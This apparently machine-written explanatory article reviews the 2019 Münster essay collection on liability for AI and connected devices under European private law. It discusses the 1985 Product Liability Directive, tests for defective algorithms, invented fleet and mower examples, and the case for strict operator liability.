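# "Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things" (Münster Colloquia, 2019): who should pay when AI causes harm

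## What is the book, and what problem did it address?

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things* (2019) is a 235-page collection of essays on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, in European private law. The authors ask who should pay when the harm comes from a machine that learns from experience, or from one of the connected devices that exchange data online (the "Internet of Things"). Sebastian Lohsse, Reiner Schulze and Dirk Staudenmayer edited the book, and the German publisher Nomos published it as the fourth volume in a series on EU law and the digital economy. The same editors returned to the subject in *Liability for AI* (2023).

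### The colloquium and the volume

The essays grew out of a colloquium in Münster on 12 and 13 April 2018. The programme, the University of Münster's *Liability for Robotics and in the Internet of Things* (2018), lists law professors from Germany, Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Lohsse and Schulze taught at Münster's Centre for European Private Law. Staudenmayer headed the contract law unit in the justice department of the European Commission, the body that proposes EU legislation. He was to open the meeting with a talk on the discussions in Brussels and chair its closing panel, so the professors would be speaking to someone close to the people who would draft any new law. However, Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2019) state in a footnote to their introduction that the text gives only their own opinion and does not bind the Commission.

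Three chapters on traditional liability follow the introduction. Gerhard Wagner writes on robot liability in general, Jean-Sébastien Borghetti on what it can mean for AI to be defective, and Cristina Amato on product liability and technical safety standards. The next five chapters cover new grounds for liability and who might bear it. Bernhard Koch asks whether product liability needs an update or a new version, and Ernst Karner reviews current rules and the case for new concepts. Gerald Spindler writes on users and operators, Georg Borges on insurance and compensation funds, and Giovanni Comandé on liability in several layers. Herbert Zech then covers the risks peculiar to self-learning software, and Miquel Martín-Casals covers proving causation. The book ends with a short report by Eva Lux of the justice ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia.

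### Fault-based, strict and product liability

When two parties have a contract, it often settles who pays if something goes wrong. The book is mainly about harm outside any contract, such as when a delivery robot knocks down a passer-by. Lawyers call liability for such harm non-contractual, or tort, liability.

The general rule in most European countries is fault-based liability, under which people must pay for harm they cause intentionally or by failing to take due care. The victim normally has to prove fault. The European Commission staff paper *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018) describes national rules that ease this burden by presuming fault unless the defendant can disprove it. Italian law has such a rule for people who carry out dangerous activities.

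Strict liability is a duty to pay whether or not anyone was careless. The victim only has to prove the damage and its cause. Lohsse and colleagues trace the spread of this idea to the industrial revolution, using the example of steam trains, whose sparks set fire to fields and forests along the track. Strict liability spread to cars, aeroplanes and nuclear power stations in the twentieth century. The usual justification, according to the Commission's staff, is that whoever runs such a thing has created a risk and profits from it.

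Product liability is a manufacturer's duty to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. Lawyers usually call it strict because the victim does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. But it is narrower than the strict liability for driving. In many countries, someone hit by a car can claim compensation from its owner or driver without showing that the car was defective. To claim from the manufacturer, the victim must show a defect.

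### The 1985 Directive

Of the three areas, only product liability had a common European text. At the time of the colloquium, this was the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), or the 1985 Directive. A directive is an EU law that each member state must write into its own legislation. The basic rule of the 1985 Directive is that a producer is liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. "Producer" includes makers of components and raw materials, firms that put their own brand on a product, and importers. If the victim cannot identify any of these, the supplier can be liable instead.

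Article 2 defines a "product" as any movable thing, even once it is part of another object or a house, and includes electricity. The original text excluded unprocessed farm produce and game, but a later amendment added them, as the official summary on EUR-Lex shows. The definition does not mention software. Lohsse and colleagues ask whether a programmer would be liable if a coding error made a connected device cause damage, or whether the word "movables" rules out liability.

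Article 4 requires the victim to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Under Article 6, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The court considers all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, how the manufacturer could reasonably expect it to be used, and when it was put into circulation. A product does not become defective merely because a better one appears later. Several of the book's contributors address the difficult question of how to apply this standard to an algorithm.

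Even a victim who proves all this can lose. Under Article 7, the manufacturer is not liable if it shows that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation, or that the scientific and technical knowledge of that time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states could choose to abolish the second defence.

Compensation is also limited. Article 9 covers death, personal injury and damage to property other than the defective product, but property damage counts only above a threshold of 500 ECU (the accounting unit that preceded the euro), which the European Commission (2018) gave as EUR 500. The property must be of a kind ordinarily meant for private use, and the victim must have used it mainly for that purpose. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. Article 16 allowed each member state to cap a manufacturer's total liability for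 deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU. The victim has three years to claim from the time when he knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer, and the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the item went into circulation.

The 1985 Directive has no rule for the operator, the person or business that keeps or runs the product, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that it does not cover the liability of service providers. Both remained matters for national law, which varied. The Commission's staff cite strict liability for motor vehicles in Germany, Austria and Italy, for aircraft in Germany and Austria, and for animals in several countries. Hungary has a broader rule on dangerous activities. The animal rules are an interesting precedent because they exist on the grounds that animals behave unpredictably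 and their keepers are best placed to take precautions. But none of the national rules the staff collected was written with digital technology in mind. The staff thought a parcel drone could reasonably count as an aircraft, but many household robots have no such obvious predecessor.

### Why learning and connected machines are difficult

To show how far AI might spread, Lohsse and colleagues describe a farmer's irrigation pump. People or animals once powered it, and later the electricity grid did. Now a connection to the cloud (computing power and software that a device reaches over the internet) makes it a "smart" pump. The system uses data from sensors in the field to work out which plants to water, how much water to use and when to buy it most cheaply. The editors think practically every product could become smart in the same way.

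The book names two sources of legal difficulty. Self-learning systems can act in ways that are not necessarily predictable, and in a connected system with many layers and participants, it may be hard, perhaps impossible, to find out what caused the damage.

To extend the editors' example, suppose the pump floods a neighbour's land. If the software learned a bad watering pattern months after the sale, the neighbour would have to prove that this amounts to a defect, and the manufacturer could reply that the defect did not exist when the pump left the factory. A claim against the farmer might also fail, because a farmer who followed the instructions and could not have foreseen the flood has arguably taken due care.

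Suppose instead that the software had learned nothing harmful. The fault might lie in a soil sensor, a wrong weather forecast, a lost connection, a botched update or an intrusion by hackers, and each may involve a different company. A wrong forecast may also fall outside product liability, because the Commission's staff note that supplying data may count as a service. Another gap is older and has nothing to do with AI. If the flood destroyed crops that the neighbour grew for sale, the 1985 Directive would give him nothing, because the crops were not for private use.

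In 2018 these were mostly predictions. The Commission's staff worked through hypothetical cases and acknowledged that they had no specific liability cases or court decisions to rely on, because the technology was not yet in mass use. They also wrote that the new products are not inherently less safe than traditional ones. They and the editors worried about uncertainty, because businesses need to know which risks to insure, and people who expect no compensation after an accident may refuse to buy the machines.

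### The policy debate of 2017 and 2018

The book appeared during a political discussion that the Commission had started in January 2017 with a policy paper, *Building a European Data Economy*, and an accompanying staff document. The European Parliament soon went much further with its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which it adopted on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Mady Delvaux, whose committee had prepared the Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), was later listed for the Münster panel.

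In the resolution, which did not change the law, Parliament asked the Commission to propose legislation and to choose, after a thorough evaluation, between strict liability and a "risk management approach", which would hold liable whoever is best able to reduce the risk. It also asked the Commission to examine compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, in the long run, a status of "electronic person" that would make the most sophisticated robots themselves liable. The last proposal was the most controversial, though Parliament also stated that for the time being responsibility must lie with a human.

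Parliament argued that traditional rules "will not suffice" once a robot can make autonomous decisions, because they would not identify who has to pay. That seems too strong. Elsewhere in the same resolution, Parliament accepted that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, and such a rule identifies who pays without any inquiry into the robot's decisions. Parliament also described the 1985 Directive as covering only "manufacturing defects" in robots, but Article 6 contains no such restriction. Parliament's argument about proof was more persuasive, since a victim may well be unable to show why an adaptive machine behaved as it did.

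The Commission moved more slowly. On 25 April 2018, twelve days after the colloquium closed, it published a broad policy paper, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, together with the staff paper on liability. By then it had also launched an Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which had two branches. The first was to help the Commission interpret the 1985 Directive, judge whether it still worked for both old and new products, and draw up guidance. The second had the wider task of examining EU and national liability law as a whole, including the position of owners, operators and insurers, and recourse (a claim by whoever compensated the victim against the party responsible for the harm). If it found the overall system inadequate, it was to recommend a better design.

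### The editors' position

Lohsse and colleagues begin by arguing that the EU is the right level at which to legislate. Data cross borders freely, so a worldwide agreement would in principle be best, but they consider one unlikely while China and the United States compete for leadership in AI. Separate national laws, meanwhile, would obstruct trade in smart products. As evidence that this trade is growing, they mention that Amazon's Echo Dot loudspeaker had been the best-selling product on Amazon.com over the previous Christmas season. However, high sales on one website do not show that differences in liability law hinder anybody. Cars cross borders too, and the liability of their owners and drivers has remained largely national. The editors concede that strict liability for operators would be new for the European legislator.

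They nevertheless lean towards it, as a supplement to product liability. Many risks depend on how and how much people use a system, and cannot easily be traced to a defect. A driverless car endangers others much as an ordinary car does. The editors find it "highly doubtful" that an operator could object that a self-learning machine is unpredictable, because the operator created the increased risk by running the machine and benefits from doing so. They are less definite about who should bear the cost in the end, and warn against rules that would discourage companies from selling smart products or customers from buying them.

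Lawmakers must also choose between one general rule for all AI and separate rules for each sector. A general rule could cover new risks as they appear and would apply uniformly. But it would have to define the special danger that justifies strict liability, and a loose definition might cover every use of AI in a smartphone. Sector-specific rules can build on long experience, for instance with road traffic and medical products, and fit better with existing law in those sectors. But they respond to new risks more slowly, because lawmakers must first assess each risk and then legislate.

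The editors favour a sector-by-sector approach. In their conclusion they write that "a careful readjustment of traditional concepts of liability will probably be sufficient". By this they mean fault-based, strict and product liability, as well as vicarious liability (under which an employer, for example, pays for the wrongs of employees), compulsory insurance and compensation funds. In their view, none of these would be enough alone, so the legislator has to combine them in layers that suit each sector. The editors present this as the outcome of the discussions in Münster and do not argue for it at length. They also leave much of the detail open, including whether a manufacturer or operator who met every safety standard and installed every update should escape liability, who should have to prove what, and whether claims need a minimum or a maximum amount.

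The German justice ministries held similar views, judging by what is known of the working group covered in Eva Lux's chapter. This was very probably the group on digitalisation and civil law that the justice ministers of the German states set up in June 2015, led by North Rhine-Westphalia. Lux and Liepin (2017), in *Ein Update für das Zivilrecht*, summarised the group's first report while both were judges on secondment to North Rhine-Westphalia's justice ministry. The group found German civil law well equipped for digital life on the whole, but foresaw a liability gap for autonomous systems. A later report, which Justiz NRW (2019) published in April 2019, opens with a part on "Robotic Law".

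The ministers had already responded to the Justizministerkonferenz's *Bericht der Länderarbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“* (2017) in a resolution of June 2017. They rejected a separate body of law for digital matters and preferred to fill gaps with targeted special provisions. Non-contractual liability for autonomous systems came first on their list of five areas that needed action, and they asked the federal justice minister to press for EU rules where necessary.

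## When is an AI system a defective product?

The case for new rules depends partly on how far manufacturers are already liable. Wagner, Borghetti, Amato and Koch address this most directly in the book. All four have difficulty with the concept of a defect, on which the 1985 Directive rests. The Directive's drafters had in mind products that are finished when they leave the factory, and Borghetti doubts that the concept suits AI at all.

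### Why Wagner starts with the manufacturer

Gerhard Wagner, of Humboldt University in Berlin, argues from economics that the law should keep the combined cost of accidents and precautions as low as possible. A precaution is worth taking only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. He would therefore place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", because a party that expects to pay for harm has a reason to take the worthwhile precautions.

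The cheapest cost avoider for an ordinary car is often the driver, who can slow down or stay at home. In *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), a summary of his chapter, Wagner explains that the same algorithm operates every car in an autonomous fleet and that the manufacturer determines how it behaves. A passenger cannot make the car brake earlier. Wagner concludes that the manufacturer is clearly the cheapest cost avoider, and perhaps the only party practically able to prevent accidents. He expects a massive shift from operators' liability to manufacturers' liability, at least for closed products, whose safety functions the user cannot alter.

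Wagner rejects shielding AI from liability, although some people fear that heavy liability will hold back a technology that could save lives. An exemption would pass the cost of accidents to the victims and weaken the manufacturer's reason to prevent them. A serious objection is that a manufacturer pays for the accidents its cars cause but receives nothing for those they prevent. If liability makes a safe self-driving car too expensive, the customer may keep driving an ordinary car and injure more people. This objection is much weaker where human drivers or their insurers also pay for the harm they cause, because the more dangerous driver then faces the higher bill.

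### Is software a product?

"Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things" asks whether the word "movables" in the 1985 Directive rules out a programmer's liability. Software inside a car is the easy case, since the car is a product and its manufacturer is responsible for all of it. The question is harder when a separate company supplies the program, especially as a download. Because the drafters added electricity by name, one could infer that they considered intangible things and chose to include only that one.

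Wagner argues that software is still a product, even when the customer downloads it. A faulty braking program causes the same crash whether it arrived on a disc or over the internet, and it would be strange if the victim's rights depended on the method of delivery. The reference to electricity can also support this view, because it shows that the drafters did not treat physical substance as essential. This view has largely prevailed. Lerch's *All Agents Created Equal?* treats the idea that software is a product as widely accepted, and the 2024 Directive now lists software expressly.

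### The tests for a defect

Lawyers call the standard of safety in Article 6 the consumer expectations test. The expectations are those of the public at large, and a judge decides whether they are legitimate, which is difficult with a new technology. In *The Notion of Defectiveness Applied to Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2020 article that cites the book's chapters, Carnat warns that the promise of safer driving will create very demanding expectations, which could make manufacturers liable for virtually every crash. But if people distrust the first self-driving cars and expect little of them, the test will be most lenient when the cars are least reliable.

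A manufacturer's statements to its customers also matter. Buyers have sued Tesla over names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which they consider misleading. Warnings shape safety expectations too, as Koch observes in a chapter that Carnat cites on this point. A manufacturer might therefore try to reduce its liability by warning of every conceivable failure. That seems inadequate for a passer-by who is knocked down by a delivery robot and has never seen its manual.

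American courts mainly use the risk/utility test for design defects. Under this test, a design is defective if a safer alternative would have prevented more harm than it cost. Lawyers disagree about whether the 1985 Directive allows this reasoning. Wagner thinks the concept of defect already involves it, because a court must consider the cost of precautions and the amount and probability of harm, much as it would in a negligence case. He therefore does not accept the common description of the Directive as strict liability. Carnat replies that Article 6 refers only to safety, so whether the manufacturer could have avoided the harm is irrelevant. Carnat's reading is closer to the text. But no product is perfectly safe, and a judge can hardly decide how much safety the public may demand without some idea of what more safety would cost. Some national courts have weighed costs and benefits despite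 the wording of Article 6.

Learning systems make the weighing harder. After almost any accident, an expert can suggest a change that would have prevented it. In conventional software, the change might be a single new rule. But a driving algorithm learns from examples, and retraining it to handle one scene may make it worse at another. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes a system for reading MRI scans that becomes better at spotting some abnormalities but significantly worse at others as it gains experience. A patient could allege that its designers should have prevented this trade-off, but no one can tell from one patient's scan whether the trade-off was bad. Lerch suggests that systems built from explicit rules may face stricter safety standards than those built with machine learning, which could reward a manufacturer for choosing the technique that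 is harder to inspect.

Wagner considers the "human driver test" inadequate. The test asks whether a competent human driver would have avoided the accident. Algorithms outperform people in many ways, but they still cause some accidents that people would avoid. A car that rarely crashes would therefore fail the test whenever it made a mistake that a person would not make. According to Carnat, Borghetti calls the comparison pointless. Carnat adds that algorithms do not reason as humans do. The economics article *Liability for robots I* (2021) similarly warns against treating human negligence and machine error as equivalent risks, because a robot replaces a person's decisions, whereas an ordinary tool only carries them out.

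Borghetti thinks any comparison between two algorithms must look at their overall results. This leads to the system-wide test, under which a court judges an algorithm by the accidents of every machine it runs. The court still needs something to compare this total with. Wagner warns that if it chooses the best algorithm on the market, only products that run this algorithm will pass. All other manufacturers will have to pay the full cost of their products' accidents, and he finds it difficult to see how fair competition could continue.

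### An example with three fleets

The following numbers are invented. Three companies, Alba, Boreal and Corvus, each have self-driving cars that cover a billion kilometres a year. Human drivers would cause 500 injury accidents over that distance. Alba's cars cause 100, Boreal's 120 and Corvus's 400, and the average accident does €400,000 of harm. One bright afternoon, a Boreal car fails to make out a white lorry against the sky and drives into it. An attentive human would have braked. (A Tesla on Autopilot crashed in a similar way in 2016.)

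The consumer expectations test doesn't settle whether the Boreal car is defective. It is defective if people are entitled to expect a car to notice a lorry in daylight, but not if they are only entitled to a car that is safer overall than a human driver. Under the human driver test, Boreal loses, even though its fleet causes 380 fewer accidents a year than human drivers would.

For the risk/utility test, suppose an extra sensor would cost Boreal €3 million a year and prevent ten such collisions, which do €4 million of harm. Suppose it would also make the cars brake for harmless shadows, causing three new accidents and €1.2 million of harm. The net benefit is €2.8 million, which is less than the sensor costs, so Boreal was right to leave it out. A court can only discover this by looking at the whole fleet, because if it considered only the type of collision the sensor prevents, it would decide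 that the design was defective.

If the court compares each fleet's total with the human figure, all three companies pass, even though Corvus's cars cause four times as many accidents as Alba's. If it compares the totals with the best algorithm's, only Alba passes, and Boreal would fail even if it reduced its accidents from 120 to 101. This second test rejects every manufacturer except the safest, however safe they all are. The table shows what each company would pay in a year if its software caused all the accidents and every victim claimed.

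| Company | Harm caused | Pays if the benchmark is a human driver | Pays if the benchmark is the best algorithm | Pays if no defect is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alba | €40 million | €0 | €0 | €40 million |
| Boreal | €48 million | €0 | €48 million | €48 million |
| Corvus | €160 million | €0 | €160 million | €160 million |

If the best algorithm is the benchmark, Boreal pays €48 million more than Alba, although its cars cause only €8 million more harm. The result is even harsher if a court compares algorithms accident by accident, because even Alba would then be liable whenever a Boreal or Corvus car would have avoided the crash. Under the 1985 Directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one appears later, but this exception does not cover the cars Boreal puts on the market after Alba's.

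Wagner's objection is convincing against this benchmark, but less so against system-wide tests in general. A court could ask whether the company could have reduced its own accident total at a reasonable cost. If Corvus could have prevented 100 accidents by spending €10 million on better training, its design would be defective, because those accidents do €40 million of harm. Boreal would pass this test, given the figures above. Carnat, drawing on the American tort scholar Mark Geistfeld, emphasises how much testing a manufacturer did before sale. Under either standard, several manufacturers could pass at the same time. The drawback is that courts would have to examine technical choices in detail.

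### Borghetti, Koch and Amato

Borghetti raises the more basic objection that weighing the risks of autonomous driving against its benefits assumes they are of the same nature and can be measured on one scale, which he considers too simple. Because the other comparisons also have problems, he asks whether defectiveness is an adequate concept for AI at all.

His doubts seem strongest outside road traffic. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) describes a wave of American lawsuits over social media and chatbots. In one, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the defective or negligent design of their platforms and for failing to warn of the danger. In another, against OpenAI, parents claim that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. Such cases have no obvious equivalent of accidents per billion kilometres,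 because a chatbot may help many people and seriously harm a few, and the two effects have no common unit.

Koch considers whether the 1985 Product Liability Directive needs an update or a new version. An update can settle whether software is a product, which he also discusses, but the meaning of defect is harder to settle this way. In the European Law Institute's paper, Koch, a main author, and Borghetti, a further author, note that software now includes any AI, but that defect and causation can still be difficult to establish, particularly where the software's output only prompted a person to take a harmful decision. Borghetti had already objected, in *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously* (2023), that the reform debate took for granted that the Directive had achieved its original aims of creating a common market and protecting consumers.

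Amato looks for the answer in product safety law, which regulates what manufacturers may sell. According to Carnat, Amato is concerned that the vague wording of Article 6 gives judges too much discretion, and that software cases involve expensive experts and knowledge that only one side has. She thinks neither manufacturers nor judges should decide alone how safe products must be. She would rely more on harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write to add detail to general safety laws. If a product did not meet the standard, the court would presume that it was defective, and the manufacturer would have to show that it was safe or that something else caused the harm. Victims could still prove that a compliant product was defective, because a standard sets only a minimum.

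This would help with the three fleets. A standard that allowed 150 accidents per billion kilometres would let Alba and Boreal pass, while Corvus would have to justify its accident rate. A fleet wouldn't have to be the safest to pass. However, someone has to choose the number and keep it up to date. According to Carnat, Spindler's chapter reports the criticism that standards develop too slowly for the technology. Carnat goes too far in suggesting that a manufacturer who followed a harmonised standard could rely on the defence in Article 7(d). That defence covers defects due to "mandatory regulations", and Carnat acknowledges that harmonised standards are voluntary.

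### Can the victim prove a defect?

A victim who has to prove that an opaque algorithm is defective may need to pay experts to examine software that even its developers cannot fully explain. But an autonomous machine can record what its sensors detected and how it reacted, which is often better evidence than a driver's memory. Devillier's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* sets out a proposal for "logging by design" from the Commission's Expert Group, of which she was a member. Manufacturers would have to build in a means of recording where this was appropriate and proportionate, given the risk, the cost and technical feasibility. If they did not, a presumption would help the victim.

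Recorded data would help establish what happened. A log might show that the Boreal car never detected the lorry, but not whether a better design was available. To prove that, the victim would need accident figures for the whole fleet and an estimate of what an alternative would have achieved. Boreal has most of this information. Even proof of a bad design may not be enough. If better training would have prevented 100 of Corvus's 400 accidents, an individual victim cannot easily show that hers was one of those 100.

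Wagner has two fallbacks if defects are too difficult to prove. One is to reverse the burden of proof, so that the manufacturer must show that its product was not defective. This puts the task on the party with the data, but the court still has to choose a test for defectiveness. The other is to drop the defect requirement, so that the manufacturer pays for any accident its system causes. This rule is attractive because Boreal pays €8 million more than Alba (last column of the table), which is exactly the difference in the harm they do, and no court has to compare algorithms.

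Other scholars have developed similar ideas. Guerra, Parisi and Pi, in *Liability for robots II*, propose that operators and victims should pay for accidents caused by their own negligence, and that manufacturers should pay for the rest. They expect this to encourage both careful use and investment in safer robots. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020), a study for its legal affairs committee, proposes strict liability for whoever is best able to control and manage a risk.

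Rules that impose liability without requiring a defect work best for machines that cause harm by colliding with people or property. Suppose a program for reading scans misses a tumour that most doctors would also have missed. The program did not cause the tumour, and a court cannot decide whether it harmed the patient without a standard for how well it should have performed. Even if lawmakers removed the defect requirement for diagnostic software, courts would still need a similar test.

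### How much control does the manufacturer have?

Wagner's case for manufacturer liability depends on control. Buiten (2022) agrees that AI shifts control from users to producers, but notes that AI's errors may be hard to foresee. The manufacturer cannot anticipate everything a system will do if it keeps learning after the sale. But it can test the system thoroughly, monitor it in use and send out updates, and usually nobody else is better placed to do so. Unpredictability is therefore a better argument against calling the manufacturer careless than against calling it the cheapest cost avoider. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, observes that the 2024 Directive's definition of a defect takes account of this continuing control.

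Users also keep some control as long as a system needs supervision. A doctor has less reason to check a program's diagnosis if the manufacturer pays for every mistake. But if the doctor pays and trusts the program more than she should, the manufacturer can spend too little on accuracy without being held liable. The defect requirement helps here because it lets a court divide responsibility. A car that never alerts an inattentive driver may have a defective design, as plaintiffs have argued against Tesla, but a driver who ignores clear and repeated alerts is mainly responsible for the harm.

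American law matches liability to control in another way, by applying different standards to different types of defect. If one car leaves the factory with a loose wheel, the manufacturer is liable no matter how careful it was, since the customer could hardly have prevented the accident. If the design of the whole model is at issue, courts mostly apply the risk/utility test, which is harder for victims to satisfy. Copies of a program are normally identical, so most faults in AI are likely to count as design faults and fall under this harder test.

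The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* argues that this approach misses an important kind of failure. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, treats a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer intended, such as an airbag that does not open in a crash. But a trained system can do something absurd without departing from any specification. The article objects that the Restatement has in effect discarded the consumer expectations test, which could deal with such a case.

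Other critics want to redesign the test for defects, as Nguyen (2026) proposes for Australian law in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2020) wanted "defect" to include cybersecurity failures and breaches of data protection law, and it wanted a special rule for products that learn and make autonomous decisions.

The American objection also challenges the system-wide test. In the ordinary sense, a car that drives into a lorry in daylight has malfunctioned, and the people in the lorry may not care that the rest of the fleet drove safely that year. If the law judges Boreal only by its fleet's overall record, they could get no compensation from the manufacturer because its cars are safe on average.

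## Should the operator, an insurer or the machine itself pay?

A victim who cannot prove a defect may still have a claim against someone other than the manufacturer. This matters most for what Wagner calls unbundled products, where the hardware and safety-related software come from different suppliers or the user can change the safety functions.

In an invented example, one company builds a robotic mower and another supplies its navigation software by subscription. The owner has made the obstacle detection less sensitive because the mower kept stopping for tall grass. The mower crosses an unfenced boundary and cuts a neighbour's foot, causing €60,000 of harm. The neighbour knows which machine injured him, but not why it failed to stop. The sensor may have been faulty, a recent software update may have mistaken his foot for grass, or the owner's setting may have caused the failure.

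### Proving which party caused the harm

Under the 1985 Directive, producers liable for the same damage are jointly liable, so the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them. But this helps the neighbour only once he has proved that each producer's part was defective and contributed to the injury. The owner is normally liable only if he was careless, and he may have used a menu that the manual invited him to use. The subscription adds another difficulty because the scope of product liability depends on the distinction between goods and services, which Wagner (2019), in *Robot, Inc*, expects AI to blur.

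Suppose an expert puts the chance that the software caused the injury at 40%, the sensor at 35% and the owner's setting at 25%. If the court requires proof that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the harm, the neighbour loses against all three, although one of them must have caused it. German courts normally require even greater certainty.

In his chapter, Miquel Martín-Casals compares this "all-or-nothing" approach with proportional liability, under which each party pays according to the probability that it caused the harm. If the neighbour could also show that both products were defective and the owner careless, he would receive €24,000 from the software company, €21,000 from the manufacturer and €15,000 from the owner. However, he would have to pursue all three and would lose part of his compensation if one was insolvent. Experts will also rarely have good grounds for such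 exact probabilities.

Martín-Casals also distinguishes general from specific causation. Accident statistics might show that the update made mowers more dangerous in general, but not that it caused this injury. He considers intervening causes too, such as the owner's change to the settings. If the manufacturer could foresee that owners would turn down an annoying safety function, the change arguably should not release the manufacturer from liability.

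Another solution he discusses is channelling, which directs all claims to one party. International conventions on nuclear accidents do this by making the plant's operator liable to victims even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. The Commission's Expert Group recommended a different solution in its 2019 report. Companies that cooperate in supplying parts of one "commercial and technological unit" should be jointly liable if the victim can show that at least one part caused the harm in a way that triggers liability, but not which part. This would help the neighbour if he could rule out the owner's setting as the cause. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) also looks to shared responsibility among those involved.

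### The case for strict operator liability

If the owner were strictly liable, the neighbour would only have to show that the mower injured him. The owner or the owner's insurer could then argue with the two companies about the cause.

The editors, Lohsse and colleagues, favour a rule that makes operators pay for a risk they create and benefit from, even if nobody can trace the harm to a defect. They cite Gerald Spindler's chapter in support, and Ernst Karner's for the point that German and Austrian law treat a driverless car much like any other car. Spindler sets out a "hybrid" concept that combines contracts, strict liability and negligence. Karner argues for a general rule on risk-based liability, which would go further than the editors' preferred sector-by-sector approach.

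Herbert Zech's chapter notes that self-learning systems are unpredictable and their results are hard to explain. It also identifies a risk specific to deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), which is that the results are only probably correct. In a later article, *Liability for AI: Public Policy Considerations*, Zech (2021) explains why he thinks strict liability suits new technologies of this kind.

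Under fault-based liability, a judge has to decide how much care was necessary, but usually knows less about the technology than its developers and may be influenced by hindsight. No one can have a duty to avoid a danger that was unknowable at the time. Under strict liability, the party that pays has to compare the technology's expected benefits with all the harm it may cause, including harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. That party therefore has a reason to use what it knows about the risks and to look for new ones, and it may also decide to use the machine less. Fault-based liability treats a careful owner who runs his mower every day the same as one who runs it once a fortnight, even though daily use exposes the neighbours to more danger.

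Zech argues that strict liability need not hold back innovation. A government that knows too little about a risk might otherwise impose a ban, whereas strict liability lets companies go ahead if they are willing to pay for the harm. Citing Spindler's chapter, he also suggests capping liability so that insurers can calculate the risk.

These arguments support strict liability for manufacturers better than for ordinary owners. Zech concludes that it should fall mainly on producers, because automation leaves users little influence beyond deciding whether to use the system. He would extend it only to operators of high-risk systems whose main business is running digital systems. A company with a fleet of delivery robots would be strictly liable, but the owner of the mower would not. German law on animals does almost the reverse. The owner of a pet dog is strictly liable, while a farmer can avoid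 liability for working animals by proving that he took proper care. This difference shows that strict liability has two separate justifications. The first is that people should pay for the risks they impose on others, whether they are private owners or businesses. The second is that liability should influence those who can reduce the risk, which favours Zech's distinction.

### German cars and French "things"

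Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a motor vehicle is liable if its operation injures someone or damages property. The keeper is usually the person who uses the vehicle for their own purposes and pays for its upkeep, and they escape liability only in narrow cases such as force majeure. Insurance is compulsory, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. These rules apply whether a person or a computer was driving. But the law covers only motor vehicles, and when the book appeared it exempted those that could not exceed 20 kilometres per hour, so it would not have covered a robotic mower.

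The French Civil Code has a much broader rule, which makes people liable for harm done by things in their keeping. In 1930, in *Jand'heur*, France's highest civil court decided that a keeper could not escape liability by proving that he was not at fault. The rule covers almost any thing, dangerous or not, although a separate statute has governed road accidents since 1985. The neighbour would therefore have a good claim against the mower's owner in France, while in Germany he would probably have to prove carelessness. France has had this rule for nearly a century, and ordinary household insurance usually covers the liability, so it is less plausible that general operator liability would stop people from buying smart machines.

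However, the French rule depends on who has the "use, direction and control" of the thing. The owner uses the mower, but it is less clear that he directs and controls it if a software company can change how it moves overnight. French courts have sometimes distinguished control of a thing's use from control of its internal structure, for instance after bottles of liquid oxygen exploded in the 1950s, so that the manufacturer could remain keeper of the structure. If courts applied this distinction to the mower, the neighbour would again have to find out what went wrong inside it.

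### Wagner's reply

Wagner would keep strict liability where it already exists, above all for road traffic, but would not extend it to all operators yet. He explains in his Oxford Law Blogs summary that users of autonomous systems are already liable if they are at fault. He thinks this is enough for a closed product, because the user can do little except misuse or interfere with the machine, and fault-based liability discourages both. Strict liability for users would move the cost of accidents away from the manufacturer, who controls the safety functions and is the cheapest cost avoider. The user could then seek recourse from the manufacturer, but Wagner considers this extra step a waste of money.

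Wagner's argument is strong for a self-driving car that its owner cannot alter. It is weaker for the mower, whose owner did influence its safety. It also leaves out the victim of an accident in which the product met the standard and nobody was careless. This person bears the loss from a risk that others found profitable or convenient. Wagner could answer that the manufacturer should be strictly liable in such cases, one of his own fallbacks, but the 1985 Directive did not provide for this.

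Wagner insists that if the existing strict liability for cars stays, motor insurers must be able to recover their costs from manufacturers. The victim of a self-driving car will normally claim from the car's motor insurer, which is a quick and reliable way to get compensation. But if the insurer can't then recover the money from the manufacturer, car owners pay for the manufacturer's mistakes through their premiums. Corvus, the most dangerous of the three invented fleets, could prevent many accidents at a reasonable cost through better training. If the owners' insurers paid for every accident and had no claim against Corvus, preventing those accidents would not directly save it any money. Insurers could charge more to cover Corvus cars, which might drive buyers away, but only if they compare premiums before choosing a car.

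Armbrüster argues in *The Future of Motor Liability and Insurance for Automated and Autonomous Driving* that automated driving does not fundamentally shift liability from motor insurance to product liability, whereas Wagner expects a massive shift towards manufacturers. Both could be right, because under Europe's compulsory motor insurance, insurers can still pay victims first and then recover much of the cost from manufacturers.

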